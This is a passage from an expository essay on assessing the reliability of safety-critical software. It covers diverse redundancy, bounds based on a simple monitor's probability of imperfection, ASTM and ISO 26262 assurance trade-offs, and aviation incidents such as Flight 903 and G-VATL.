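The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand, and neither fails on the rest. Each program's overall probability of failure is 10<sup>−3</sup>, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 10<sup>−6</sup>. But both programs fail on 1% of the hard demands, which is 10<sup>−4</sup> of all demands. The true probability that both fail is therefore a hundred times the product, and almost all of it comes from the covariance.

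Littlewood and Miller's extension also allows a negative covariance. If one method does badly where the other does well, the pair can be more reliable than if their failures were independent. But an assessor has to know the covariance, and testing can't measure one that small. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. After a hundred years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of over 300.

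Cheaper programs don't remove this difficulty. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again because large language models have made them much cheaper to produce. The lower cost weakens Sha's third postulate, but if the same model writes every version, many of them seem likely to fail on the same inputs.

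Engineers have tried to compensate for dependence between channels by making cautious claims about each one. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe talking to engineers involved in licensing a protection system with two software channels, either of which could act alone. The system's required probability of failure on demand was 10<sup>−6</sup>. The engineers claimed 10<sup>−4</sup> for one channel and 10<sup>−2</sup> for the other and multiplied them, arguing that both claims were cautious enough to make up for some dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo were sceptical because nobody had shown that the claims were cautious enough to do so.

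They propose that the assessor also state how much doubt there is that the channels are at least as good as independent. Tests of the whole system can then reduce that doubt. If the true channel figures are no worse than 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−3</sup>, an assessor with a 10% doubt would need 43,667 failure-free demands to support the claim of 10<sup>−6</sup>, while one with a 1% doubt would need only 1,055. A strong claim for two complex channels is therefore possible, but the amount of testing depends heavily on the assessor's doubt, and either value is hard to justify.

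### A product that an assessor can defend

Sizewell B suggested a different approach. The station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on software and does much more than the basic job, including testing its own hardware and managing its spare equipment. Its program has about 100,000 lines, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the target was a modest 10<sup>−3</sup>. The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less and doesn't rely on software.

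In their 2012 paper, Littlewood and Rushby, one of whom worked on assessing this arrangement in the early 1990s, suggest that the secondary system was simple enough for engineers to claim its design had no faults. A regulator would be unlikely to accept this claim as certain but might accept that it is very probably true. The paper shows how to combine this probability with the complex system's probability of failure.

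A channel is *perfect* if it will never fail in the critical way, however long it operates. Perfection requires less than correctness, since a perfect channel may still break a minor requirement that doesn't affect safety. The *probability of imperfection* is the probability that the channel contains a fault that could make it fail critically. One way to picture this probability is as the share of programs with at least one such fault, out of all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same job using the same process.

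Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that B is imperfect. The bound takes five steps:

1. If A works, the reactor shuts down, whatever state B is in.
2. If A fails but B is perfect, B shuts the reactor down.
3. The system can therefore fail only if A fails *and* B is imperfect. An imperfect B would still work on many demands, but the argument assumes the worst, that it fails every time A does. This gives P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
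4. By the rules of probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect). B either had a fault before this demand arrived or it didn't, and that fact reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. So the first factor is just p<sub>A</sub>.
5. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

The fourth step would not work if p<sub>B</sub> were B's probability of *failing*. If B fails on a demand, the demand is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail too. Imperfection is a fixed property of B, so knowing that B is imperfect doesn't indicate whether a particular demand is hard. Because of the third step, the bound holds even if B's faults affect exactly the demands on which A is more likely to fail.

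In the earlier example, two complex channels, each with a failure probability of 10<sup>−3</sup>, failed together with probability 10<sup>−4</sup>. If a simple channel with a probability of imperfection of 10<sup>−2</sup> replaces one of them, the probability that both channels fail together is at most 10<sup>−5</sup>. The simple channel's number looks worse than the one it replaces, but the resulting claim is ten times stronger, and the assessor doesn't need to know any covariance.

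Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, note that a program's chance of surviving any period, however long, is at least its probability of being perfect. In the fleet that flies 10 million hours, a given catastrophic failure with a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> an hour has about a 1% chance of happening during the fleet's life. A monitor with a 1% probability of imperfection has at least a 99% chance of never failing over the same period. No feasible test could establish the failure rate, but proof and exhaustive testing of a simple part might well justify 99% confidence that it has no dangerous fault. The two claims still aren't equivalent, because any fault in the monitor would be present in every aircraft and the failure may happen repeatedly.

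At Sizewell B, both channels watch the reactor and either can act. In an aircraft, the complex component usually does all the work while the monitor only checks it. Littlewood and Rushby adapt the bound to this case by replacing p<sub>A</sub> with a rate. If the complex component violates a safety property at a rate of F<sub>A</sub> per hour, and the monitor has a probability of imperfection p<sub>B</sub> with respect to missed detections, then

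rate of missed failures ≤ M + F<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>,

where M covers failures of anything the two share, such as a sensor. For example, if the component violates the property once in 100,000 hours and p<sub>B</sub> is 10<sup>−3</sup>, the product is 10<sup>−8</sup> an hour. False alarms need a separate calculation, in which the monitor has to carry the whole burden.

### Shared causes and claim limits

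So far, the derivation has treated p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> as known. An assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would be a reason to doubt the simple channel too.

Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the hazard well or badly. If they understood it well, p<sub>A</sub> is 10<sup>−4</sup> and p<sub>B</sub> is 10<sup>−3</sup>. If they understood it badly, the values are 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−1</sup>. Multiplying the two averages gives about 2.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, but the assessor should average the two products, which gives 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Ignoring the fact that both probabilities depend on the developers' understanding makes the system look about twice as safe as the assessor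 has reason to believe.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that only shared causes can justify such a link, such as a shared sensor, a shared mechanism or a shared misunderstanding of the requirements. They don't think hard demands should create one, because proof that a channel is perfect covers hard and easy demands alike. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later seem to allow a little more, saying that a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult and so lower an assessor's confidence in B.

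To deal with the link, the 2012 paper adds a term C, which has nothing to do with the complexity C in Sha's formula. It is the assessor's probability that some shared cause defeats both channels. The paper assumes that if such a cause exists, the system fails on every demand. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>,

where P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's average estimates, leaving shared causes aside. In their worked example, C is 10<sup>−5</sup>, P<sub>A</sub> is 10<sup>−3</sup> and P<sub>B</sub> is 10<sup>−2</sup>:

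10<sup>−5</sup> + (1 − 10<sup>−5</sup>) × 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

Adding the simple channel makes the safety claim about 50 times stronger than it would be with the complex channel alone, even though the assessor allows a one in a hundred chance that the simple channel is faulty.

Half of the total now comes from C. If better proofs reduced P<sub>B</sub> from 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup>, the product would fall to 10<sup>−7</sup>, but the total would fall only to about 1.01 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Beyond this point, simplifying the monitor or checking it more thoroughly brings almost no benefit. Designers would do better to look for things the two channels share.

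The value of C comes from a practice that British assessors call a *claim limit*. They commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup> for any system, however good the evidence looks. The recommended limit on shared causes in civil nuclear systems is 10<sup>−5</sup>. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly justify 10<sup>−7</sup> for the shared causes themselves, because the two channels have so little in common. They use the larger figure of 10<sup>−5</sup> so that C can also cover any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs.

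This means the formula can't support the most ambitious targets. Zhao and colleagues cite a claim of 10<sup>−9</sup> per demand for the combined safety systems of a reactor design proposed for Britain. With C at 10<sup>−5</sup>, the lowest failure probability the formula can support is at least 10,000 times higher. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that perhaps people should distrust claims of such extreme reliability, or perhaps the method is too crude because it lumps real shared causes together with linked beliefs.

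Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about monitored aircraft systems, for which they use only M, the term for shared mechanisms. The monitor checks a safety property while the complex component follows a detailed list of functions, so they consider the two different enough for an assessor to treat beliefs about them as independent. Good design can then make M small. In October 2008, however, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth in Australia because its software used a poor method to filter spikes out of the data on the angle of the airflow, and that software had no diverse backup. Littlewood and Rushby take the case as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

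Another way to handle linked beliefs avoids C. Littlewood and Rushby credit it to a later paper by Littlewood and Povyakalo and sum it up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p<sub>A</sub> is below 10<sup>−4</sup> and 90% confident that p<sub>B</sub> is below 10<sup>−4</sup>. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 15%, no matter how the two beliefs are linked. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that both claims hold, which would put the system's failure probability below 10<sup>−8</sup>.

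This needs no assumption about independence, but it leaves a 15% doubt and sets no limit on how bad the system might be if one of the claims is wrong. The result is a level of confidence that the system meets a target, which isn't enough to calculate the probability that it will fail. An authority that wants 99% confidence would need the two doubts to add up to no more than 1%, which would require very strong evidence for each channel.

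### Where the probability of imperfection comes from

Even a reader who accepts the algebra could object that p<sub>B</sub> is a guess. Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, and say they therefore chose a very cautious value for their example. They consider values from 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> credible. An assessor would start from a prior belief and adjust it for how much of the channel the engineers had formally verified, how complex the design was, and how trustworthy the specification and proving tools were. A single failure in the final tests would invalidate the claim, because it would prove that the channel is imperfect.

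Littlewood and Rushby also argue that the industry already produces evidence that software has no faults, without calling it that. Developers of the most critical aircraft software follow a guideline, DO-178B at the time, that has them review requirements, trace code and test thoroughly. None of this measures a failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby think it makes most sense as a way to become confident that the software has no faults, and they see the good record of such software as support. Daniels and Tudor note that standards differ on whether to accept statistical claims about software reliability. IEC 61508-3 accepts them, while DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, rejects them. An engineer might therefore use the bound to understand why a simple monitor helps, but be unable to submit it as evidence for approval.

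Testing doesn't always improve the estimate. Littlewood and Rushby cite work suggesting that each demand without a failure makes perfection more likely, but Zhao and colleagues report that, in the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests doesn't increase confidence in perfection. A program that fails once in a trillion demands would pass almost any test, so an assessor can't use a successful test to tell it from a perfect one. How much the assessor learns depends on how likely such nearly perfect programs seemed beforehand, and few assessors can estimate that probability.

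Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*. A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below some small number ε. For a reactor that makes two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years, an ε of about 10<sup>−4</sup> gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails in the reactor's lifetime. In practice, such a channel would look perfect to everyone who used it. If p<sub>B</sub> is now the probability that channel B is *not* quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

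P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p<sub>B</sub>) + p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

The new first term allows for the case where B is quasi-perfect but fails anyway. Tests can now raise the assessor's confidence because they help distinguish a channel with a failure probability below ε from one with a much higher one. Zhao and colleagues show that, for some combinations of numbers, the new bound is less pessimistic than the old one after testing.

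The bound depends heavily on ε, though. With p<sub>A</sub> at 10<sup>−3</sup> and p<sub>B</sub> at 10<sup>−2</sup>, an ε of 10<sup>−4</sup> gives a bound of about 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, eleven times worse than the bound for a possibly perfect channel with the same numbers. An ε of 10<sup>−6</sup> lowers it to 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. But testing alone would take about three million failure-free demands to show, with 95% confidence, that a channel fails less than once in a million demands. Most of the evidence would therefore still have to come from proof and analysis, which are feasible only if the channel is simple enough.

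## How much a monitor relaxes the proof required of the component

The bound on missed failures implies that the less likely a monitor is to contain a dangerous fault, the more often the complex component can misbehave without the system missing its overall target. Similarly, if the monitor meets a high assurance level, certification standards may allow engineers to develop the component to a lower level than its hazard would otherwise require.

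Regulators use assurance levels because no one can measure the rate of design mistakes in advance. When Airbus objected to a draft rule that treated an assurance level as a safety objective, EASA partially accepted the comment. It explained that, for development errors, it translates a target such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process. A monitor therefore changes how much evidence about that process the authority expects for each part.

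### From level A to level C

If a single component does the whole job and its failure could be catastrophic, it has to meet level A. Fenn and colleagues describe a split from ARP4754A, an industry guideline for developing civil aircraft, in which a simple monitor has to meet level A and the complex function has to meet level C. Under this split, a wrong command from the function does harm only if the monitor lets it through.

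A monitor that disconnects a faulty function only protects against wrong commands. The aircraft then has to manage without the function, so disconnecting it makes sense only if losing it is less dangerous than letting it malfunction. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes malfunction and unintended function as often more serious than loss of function. But a delivery drone can't do without steering, so it also needs a level A fallback.

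Even with the fallback in place, Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for the reduction to level C:

- The complex function must still reach at least level C, and the designer may take credit for the architecture only once.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the function, under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the function may cause the monitor to fail.

The rule about credit prevents designers from adding one reduction in the required level to another. Suppose an aircraft has two independent navigation systems, and its maker has already used the second to justify developing the first to level C. If the maker then puts a monitor inside the first system, it can't use that monitor to justify an even lower level for the system's software.

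Fenn and colleagues think partitioning or isolation could in principle meet the condition about the monitor's own failures, but they doubt that a machine-learned function can meet the other two. Without an agreed way to show that a neural network has reached any level, lowering the required level from A to C doesn't by itself make the network acceptable.

ARP4754B has since replaced the version discussed above. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from a software vendor, reports that the general principles for assigning levels remain in the standard, while the detailed steps have moved to a companion document, ARP4761A. An applicant who wants to use the exchange now has to reconcile the two documents.

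### When a condition fails

Relaxing the proof required of the component depends on the monitor being independent of it, covering the whole hazard, controlling every route to the motors, and having a fallback that is always ready. A weakness in any of these can cancel the benefit, however well engineers have verified the monitor's code.

*Independence* fails when one event disables both parts. For example, if the drone's network and monitor share a position sensor that gives dangerously wrong readings once in a million hours, the system can fail at that rate even if both programs are perfect. The shared term M in the bound is then at least 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour.

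The monitor's specification can also depend on the component's development, which is less obvious. Engineers may discover while developing the network that it performs badly in low sun, and program the monitor to switch to the fallback in those conditions. Fenn and colleagues point out that the switching rule may then come from work done to a lower standard than the monitor requires. If the level C tests missed a second problem, with wet roofs, a level A monitor will correctly implement an incomplete list of conditions.

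*Coverage* fails when the component can cause harm in a way the monitor doesn't check for. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor's specification covers 99% of those mistakes. The remaining 1% reach the motors at a rate of 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. Proving that the monitor meets its specification can't reduce that rate, because the specification doesn't cover those mistakes.

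The monitor is also ineffective if the component can get around it. The drone's network might be able to send commands over a maintenance connection that bypasses the switch, in which case the monitor could detect the danger and trigger the switch without stopping the drone. The network might also be able to overwrite the stored geofence. To rule out both, engineers have to examine every connection to the motors and every program that can write to the monitor's memory.

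Detecting a problem achieves nothing if the *fallback* isn't ready. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the fallback work in all foreseeable operating conditions and not be vulnerable to whatever causes the component to fail. How often the monitor switches to the fallback also matters. Unlike a parachute that a drone needs once in ten years, a return-to-depot controller that takes over twice an hour does a substantial part of the flying, so its safety in routine operation matters as much as its performance in an emergency.

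### What ASTM requires of each part

The most detailed rules for such a system come from the standards organisation ASTM International. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, was written for drones, though ASTM expects that crewed aircraft and ground systems may use it too. It divides the trusted part of the system into four and requires each to meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, working group members from the FAA, Boeing, the German Aerospace Center and elsewhere, describe the revision in *ASTM F3269*. They base the level on the job that the component does, so if that job calls for level A, all four trusted parts need level A.

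| Part | Main requirements | In the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Clean up untrusted data and check all data for consistency | Flags a position that jumps 500 metres while the measured speed stays at 15 metres per second |
| Monitor | Watch the component's output or the aircraft's behaviour continuously, and detect that the aircraft will leave its safe state | Compares the position with the geofence |
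| Switch | Obey only the monitor, and connect exactly one source of commands at all times | Sends the motors commands from the network or the fallback, but never both |
| Fallback | Use only trusted data, have its output ready when the monitor selects it, and keep the aircraft within its limits | Turns the drone round or releases the parachute |

The designer must also work out where the system gives any protection at all. ASTM's method starts with every condition in which the aircraft is expected to operate. For each monitor, the designer finds the set of conditions in which engineers can assure that it will detect misbehaviour. For each fallback, they find the set in which it can keep the aircraft safe. If D<sub>M</sub> combines the sets for all the monitors and D<sub>R</sub> those for all the fallbacks, the covered region is

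D<sub>RTA</sub> = D<sub>M</sub> ∩ D<sub>R</sub>.

The symbol ∩ means that a condition must belong to both sets. Suppose an operator wants the drone to cruise anywhere between 10 and 120 metres above the ground. The monitor has a reliable position only above 20 metres, and the parachute works only above 30, so the covered region is 30 to 120 metres. Adding an emergency landing that works below 40 metres extends it down to 20. Between 10 and 20 metres the drone would still have a fallback but no working monitor, so the operator must find a better position sensor or forbid cruising there. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this choice for any gap in coverage. ASTM requires the designer to make it, because the system must operate only within the covered region.

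Within that region, the designer sets an outer limit and an inner limit that triggers the fallback, much like Safeguard's boundaries. The gap between them must allow for every delay, from the sensor's reading through the monitor's decision to the end of the recovery manoeuvre. Control may return to the component once its behaviour is acceptable again, but the switch must not jolt the aircraft.

A larger system may use several monitors, such as one for the geofence and one for other aircraft. If one recommends a parachute and the other a steep turn, an *arbitrator* has to choose, because the switch must receive a single order. The arbitrator is part of the monitor and has to meet the same assurance level. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on it.

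The ASTM standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for best practices. Covering the region and accounting for delays are requirements. The best practices include keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate, preventing rapid switching between the component and the fallback, and not using a monitor to make up for a poorly designed component. The last of these has become part of a larger disagreement.

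### Does the component still need evidence of its own?

ASTM defines a complex function as one that hasn't gone through accepted development assurance. This includes neural networks, but also ordinary products whose makers can't or won't supply the usual documents. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the 2017 and 2021 editions, shows that ASTM first assumed the function would not be certified. Because the function's quality was unknown, the 2017 edition did not allow it to be the only means of controlling the aircraft. The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, lets designers use monitoring instead of conventional assurance or alongside it.

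Brat and Pai, whose principles for NASA keep the component's own assurance work in place, disagree.

One argument for ASTM's position is that a monitor lets manufacturers use components that conventional assurance would exclude. A drone maker might want to use a car component with millions of hours of service, but the supplier may not release the source code, and the development records won't match aviation's rules. The maker can also improve the component after approval with less recertification, because the safety claim depends on parts that haven't changed.

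Nagarajan and colleagues add that this could make flying safer. Their example is an autopilot that learns during flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a trusted fallback takes over, and the pilot can still disconnect the system or take the controls. Without this protection, certification costs would keep such an autopilot out of small aircraft, whose pilots might benefit from it. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps that behaviour from affecting safety.

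Brat and Pai reply that an authority approves the whole aircraft, and that a component and a monitor may interact in hazardous ways that neither shows alone. Evidence about the component gives a second layer of defence against such interactions. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* advised as early as 1988 that a single fail-safe design technique is seldom adequate alone, and listed design integrity, backups and isolation among the techniques.

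They also use ASTM's warning about poor design to support their own position. They argue that if designers shouldn't use a monitor to excuse a poor component, somebody has to decide whether the component is poor, and assurance objectives are the way to do that. This is a fair point, but ASTM's warning is only a best practice, so a designer could ignore it and still comply with the standard.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. ASTM also recommends appropriate design, testing and validation of the complex function. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a component gets partial credit for any assurance its developers have already done. The open question is how much evidence the component needs when its developers can't produce the conventional kind.

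The bound from the previous section gives a rough answer. Suppose the monitor has a probability of imperfection of 10<sup>−3</sup>, and ignore shared causes. To meet an airliner's target of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, the component may violate the safety property at most once in a million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing would take about three million failure-free hours, so an engineer would need a good deal of other evidence about the component. This supports the NASA position.

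For a drone, the target might be one death per million flight hours. Even if every violation the monitor missed killed somebody, the drone could meet that target with a component that violated the property once in 1,000 hours. About 3,000 failure-free hours would support that claim, or 300 hours each for ten test drones. A maker could run these tests without access to the source code, provided they resemble real flights. ASTM's position is therefore much easier to defend for the small aircraft it mainly had in mind than for airliners.

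Both calculations assume that the monitor covers the whole hazard. Where it doesn't, the component's own quality is the only protection, and the ASTM position becomes hard to defend for any aircraft. If engineers could prove complete coverage and a fallback that always works, a bad component would mostly cause inconvenience by triggering the fallback too often.

NASA and the FAA sought industry research on alternatives to conventional development assurance. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* applies a monitor to the combined flight and engine controls of a notional vertical-takeoff aircraft.

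### The same exchange on roads and railways

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, makes this exchange explicit. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, which is the reverse of aviation's order. Below A is QM (quality management), which calls for ordinary good practice without special safety measures.

Suppose a lane-keeping system can turn the steering wheel, and a sudden hard turn at speed would be dangerous enough to rate level D. The safety requirement is that the system must never apply more than a certain force. Engineers can divide this requirement between two independent parts in three ways:

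- D(D) + QM(D)
- C(D) + A(D)
- B(D) + B(D).

The letter in brackets is the original level. With the first option, a simple limiter at level D cuts off any excessive force, and the complex lane-keeping software needs only ordinary quality management. With the last option, two parts of similar quality share the burden of proof.

The relaxation applies to design mistakes, while the targets for random hardware failures don't change. Each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the engineers must show that no shared cause or interference defeats both. They still have to integrate the parts to level D. On paper, the QM option goes further than the usual aviation split, which keeps the complex function at level C. It comes close to ASTM's position but adds a strict requirement that the parts be independent.

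German carmakers developed a practical way to meet that condition for engines whose throttle is controlled by a computer instead of a cable from the pedal. Their shared design, E-Gas, has three levels. Level 1 runs the engine. Level 2 uses a simpler calculation to find how much torque the pedal position permits, and compares that limit with an estimate of the torque the engine is delivering. If the engine delivers too much, Level 2 intervenes.

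Levels 1 and 2 normally run on the same processor, so a broken processor could make both fail. To catch this, Level 3 uses a separate monitoring chip that keeps sending the processor test questions. If the answers are wrong or late, the hardware cuts power to the throttle and fuel injection. The chip contains almost no engine-specific logic, which keeps it simple. The design relies on the driver being able to cope with a sudden loss of power.

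Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a *doer/checker* pair for self-driving cars. A complex doer plans the car's movements, and a more rigorously developed checker shuts the pair down if a plan is unsafe. Shutting down on a motorway would itself be dangerous because there is no driver to take over. The car therefore needs a second system that can bring it to a safe stop, and this system needs its own assurance.

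Railways can often use an easier fallback, which is to stop the train. An interlocking is the system that sets points and signals so that two trains never receive conflicting routes. Elektra, an Austrian electronic interlocking from the late 1980s, has two channels. One carries out the signaller's requests, and the other, the *safety bag*, checks the resulting commands against a separate set of safety rules. Different programmers wrote the two channels in different languages, and a command takes effect only if both channels agree. If they disagree, the system can leave the signal at red and the train waits.

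## When a correct monitor checks the wrong thing

A safety bag like Elektra's can be no better than the safety rules it checks. Even if engineers prove that a monitor follows its specification, it may act at the wrong moment, because the condition in the specification is only a proxy for the danger.

*Fidelity* is how closely the condition a monitor checks matches the danger it is meant to detect. The delivery drone's monitor checks whether the drone's position is inside a polygon, but the danger is that the drone will hit somebody. A drone just outside the polygon may be above a locked warehouse yard, where it endangers nobody, while one well inside may be heading for a crane that went up last week. A monitor is correct if it implements its specification, so a correct monitor can still have low fidelity if the specification doesn't match the danger. Littlewood and Rushby point out that software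 tools can now generate a provably correct monitor from a written condition, but somebody still has to choose the condition.

### Flight 903: real motion that looked like bad data

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, levelled off at 16,000 feet on its way to Miami. The pilots thought the autothrottle was holding their speed at 210 knots, but it wasn't engaged. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots and stalled, then rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet. During the upset, the pilots' main flight displays vanished for two or three seconds, leaving a white diagonal line across each screen. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

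NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators to the FAA, explains why. The computers that drew the displays checked how fast readings such as roll angle, pitch angle and airspeed were changing. If a reading changed faster than a fixed threshold (40 degrees per second for roll), the computer reset itself and spent several seconds testing whether the data was reliable. The designers wanted to keep pilots from seeing false readings. An airliner hardly ever rolls that fast in ordinary flight, so such a reading probably means a fault, but Flight 903 had stalled and really was rolling that fast.

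The monitor did what its specification required, so Littlewood and Rushby call its action inappropriate rather than incorrect. They say the reset affected an avionics bus (a data link between instruments), not the display computers.

NTSB (1997) attributed the upset to the crew, who let the speed fall too low and then didn't use proper stall recovery techniques. The blank screens didn't cause it, but the reset left the crew with only standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude, and American Airlines taught its pilots to recognise unusual attitudes on the main displays. The crew recovered, but according to the Aviation Safety Network, the forces on the tail fin exceeded its design limit and apparently reached its ultimate limit.

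The NTSB wanted Airbus to change the software so that this reset could not happen during an upset, and wanted airlines to warn their crews in the meantime. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that the equipment had enough information to check a much better condition, and conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution. They suggest a fault-tolerant data link, a comparison of several sensors, or checksums, which let a receiver detect whether data has changed in transit. A checksum would have accepted Flight 903's readings, because they were extreme but undamaged.

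### Why fidelity is a matter of reliability

Littlewood and Rushby measure a condition's fidelity as a reliability, which is how often the condition gives the right answer. They reject counting a poor condition in the monitor's probability of imperfection, because perfection is a fixed property of a program, while a condition models something outside the computer and may work well in some cases and badly in others. The roll threshold, for example, was a good test for faulty data in ordinary flight but a very bad one in a stall.

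This weakens the bound on missed failures, because the condition may work worst in the very situations where the component tends to fail.

Suppose the delivery drone spends a tenth of its time near tall buildings. Reflected satellite signals there make the monitor miss one boundary violation in ten, and it misses none elsewhere. Its miss rate averaged over flying time is 1%. But if half of the network's boundary violations happen near tall buildings, the monitor misses 5% of them. Multiplying the network's average violation rate by the monitor's average miss rate would therefore understate the rate of undetected violations by a factor of five, as it did for two complex channels.

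### When false alarms are the larger risk

Littlewood and Rushby extend their bound on missed failures to include false alarms and the cost of each kind of error. The result is a formula for the risk of a monitored system, measured as expected cost per hour:

risk ≤ c<sub>1</sub>(M<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B1</sub>) + c<sub>2</sub>(M<sub>2</sub> + F<sub>B2|np</sub> × P<sub>B2</sub>)

The first half covers missed detections, and the second half covers false alarms. The table gives invented values for a delivery drone whose fallback is a parachute.

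| Symbol | Meaning | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| c<sub>1</sub> | Cost of a missed failure | £10 million |
| M<sub>1</sub> | Rate of missed failures caused by anything the component and monitor share | 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour |
| F<sub>A</sub> | Rate at which the component violates the safety property, leaving out shared causes | 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour |
| P<sub>B1</sub> | Probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause a missed detection | 10<sup>−3</sup> |
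| c<sub>2</sub> | Cost of a false alarm | £100,000 |
| M<sub>2</sub> | Rate of false alarms caused by anything the two share | 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour |
| F<sub>B2\|np</sub> | Rate of false alarms from the monitor *if* it has a fault that could cause them ("np" means "not perfect") | 0.1 per hour |
| P<sub>B2</sub> | Probability that the monitor has such a fault | 10<sup>−3</sup> |

Without a monitor, the network's mistakes would cost about 10<sup>−4</sup> × £10 million = £1,000 an hour. With a monitor, missed failures cost £10 million × (10<sup>−8</sup> + 10<sup>−7</sup>) = £1.10 an hour, and false alarms cost £100,000 × (10<sup>−6</sup> + 10<sup>−4</sup>) = £10.10 an hour. The monitor is well worth having, but false alarms make up 90% of the remaining risk.

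False alarms dominate even though P<sub>B1</sub> and P<sub>B2</sub> are equal. A missed detection does harm only when the network has also made a mistake, which is rare, but a faulty monitor can raise a false alarm in any hour of flight, even if nothing else fails. Littlewood and Rushby therefore think that 10<sup>−3</sup> is good enough for P<sub>B1</sub>, but that P<sub>B2</sub> may have to be as low as 10<sup>−6</sup> if false alarms have serious consequences.

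Making P<sub>B1</sub> ten times smaller would save the operator only 90 pence an hour. Testing would save much more, because it would soon expose a faulty monitor that raises an alarm every ten hours. About 3,000 hours without a false alarm would support a value of 10<sup>−3</sup> per hour for F<sub>B2|np</sub>, which reduces the cost of false alarms to 20 pence an hour. A gentler fallback would save even more. If a false alarm only sends the drone back to its depot, at a cost of £10, false alarms cost about a tenth of a penny an hour.

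At the other extreme, a false alarm might do as much harm as a missed failure, as it could have done on Flight 903. If c<sub>2</sub> is £10 million, the total is about £1,011 an hour, and the operator would be slightly better off without the monitor.

None of the formula's eight symbols represents fidelity, which is how well the monitored condition matches the danger. The formula measures the monitor against the condition in its specification, so a perfect monitor has P<sub>B1</sub> and P<sub>B2</sub> of zero even if that condition fits the danger badly. If the drone strays over the locked warehouse yard once in 10,000 hours, a perfect monitor will still release the parachute each time, adding an average cost of £10 an hour. Littlewood and Rushby say there is little point in demanding a high probability of perfection from a monitor whose condition is a poor indicator of danger.

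### G-VATL: a warning held back

Designers can reduce false alarms by restricting when a monitor may act, but the condition they use to restrict it may not accurately reflect the real situation. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340-600 registered as G-VATL was flying from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported its findings in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007). Each of the four engines drew fuel from its own inner wing tank. Two fuel computers, one in charge and one on standby, kept those tanks supplied from the aircraft's other tanks.

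About three hours after take-off, the computer in charge stopped sending commands to the pumps and valves, and it stopped sending warnings to the crew. The standby computer didn't take over, probably because earlier faults had given it a lower health score. Almost eight hours later, one engine ran out of fuel. A second engine was losing power but recovered after the captain opened the valves that let the engines share fuel. The aircraft still had over 25 tonnes of fuel, most of it in the wrong tanks. It landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

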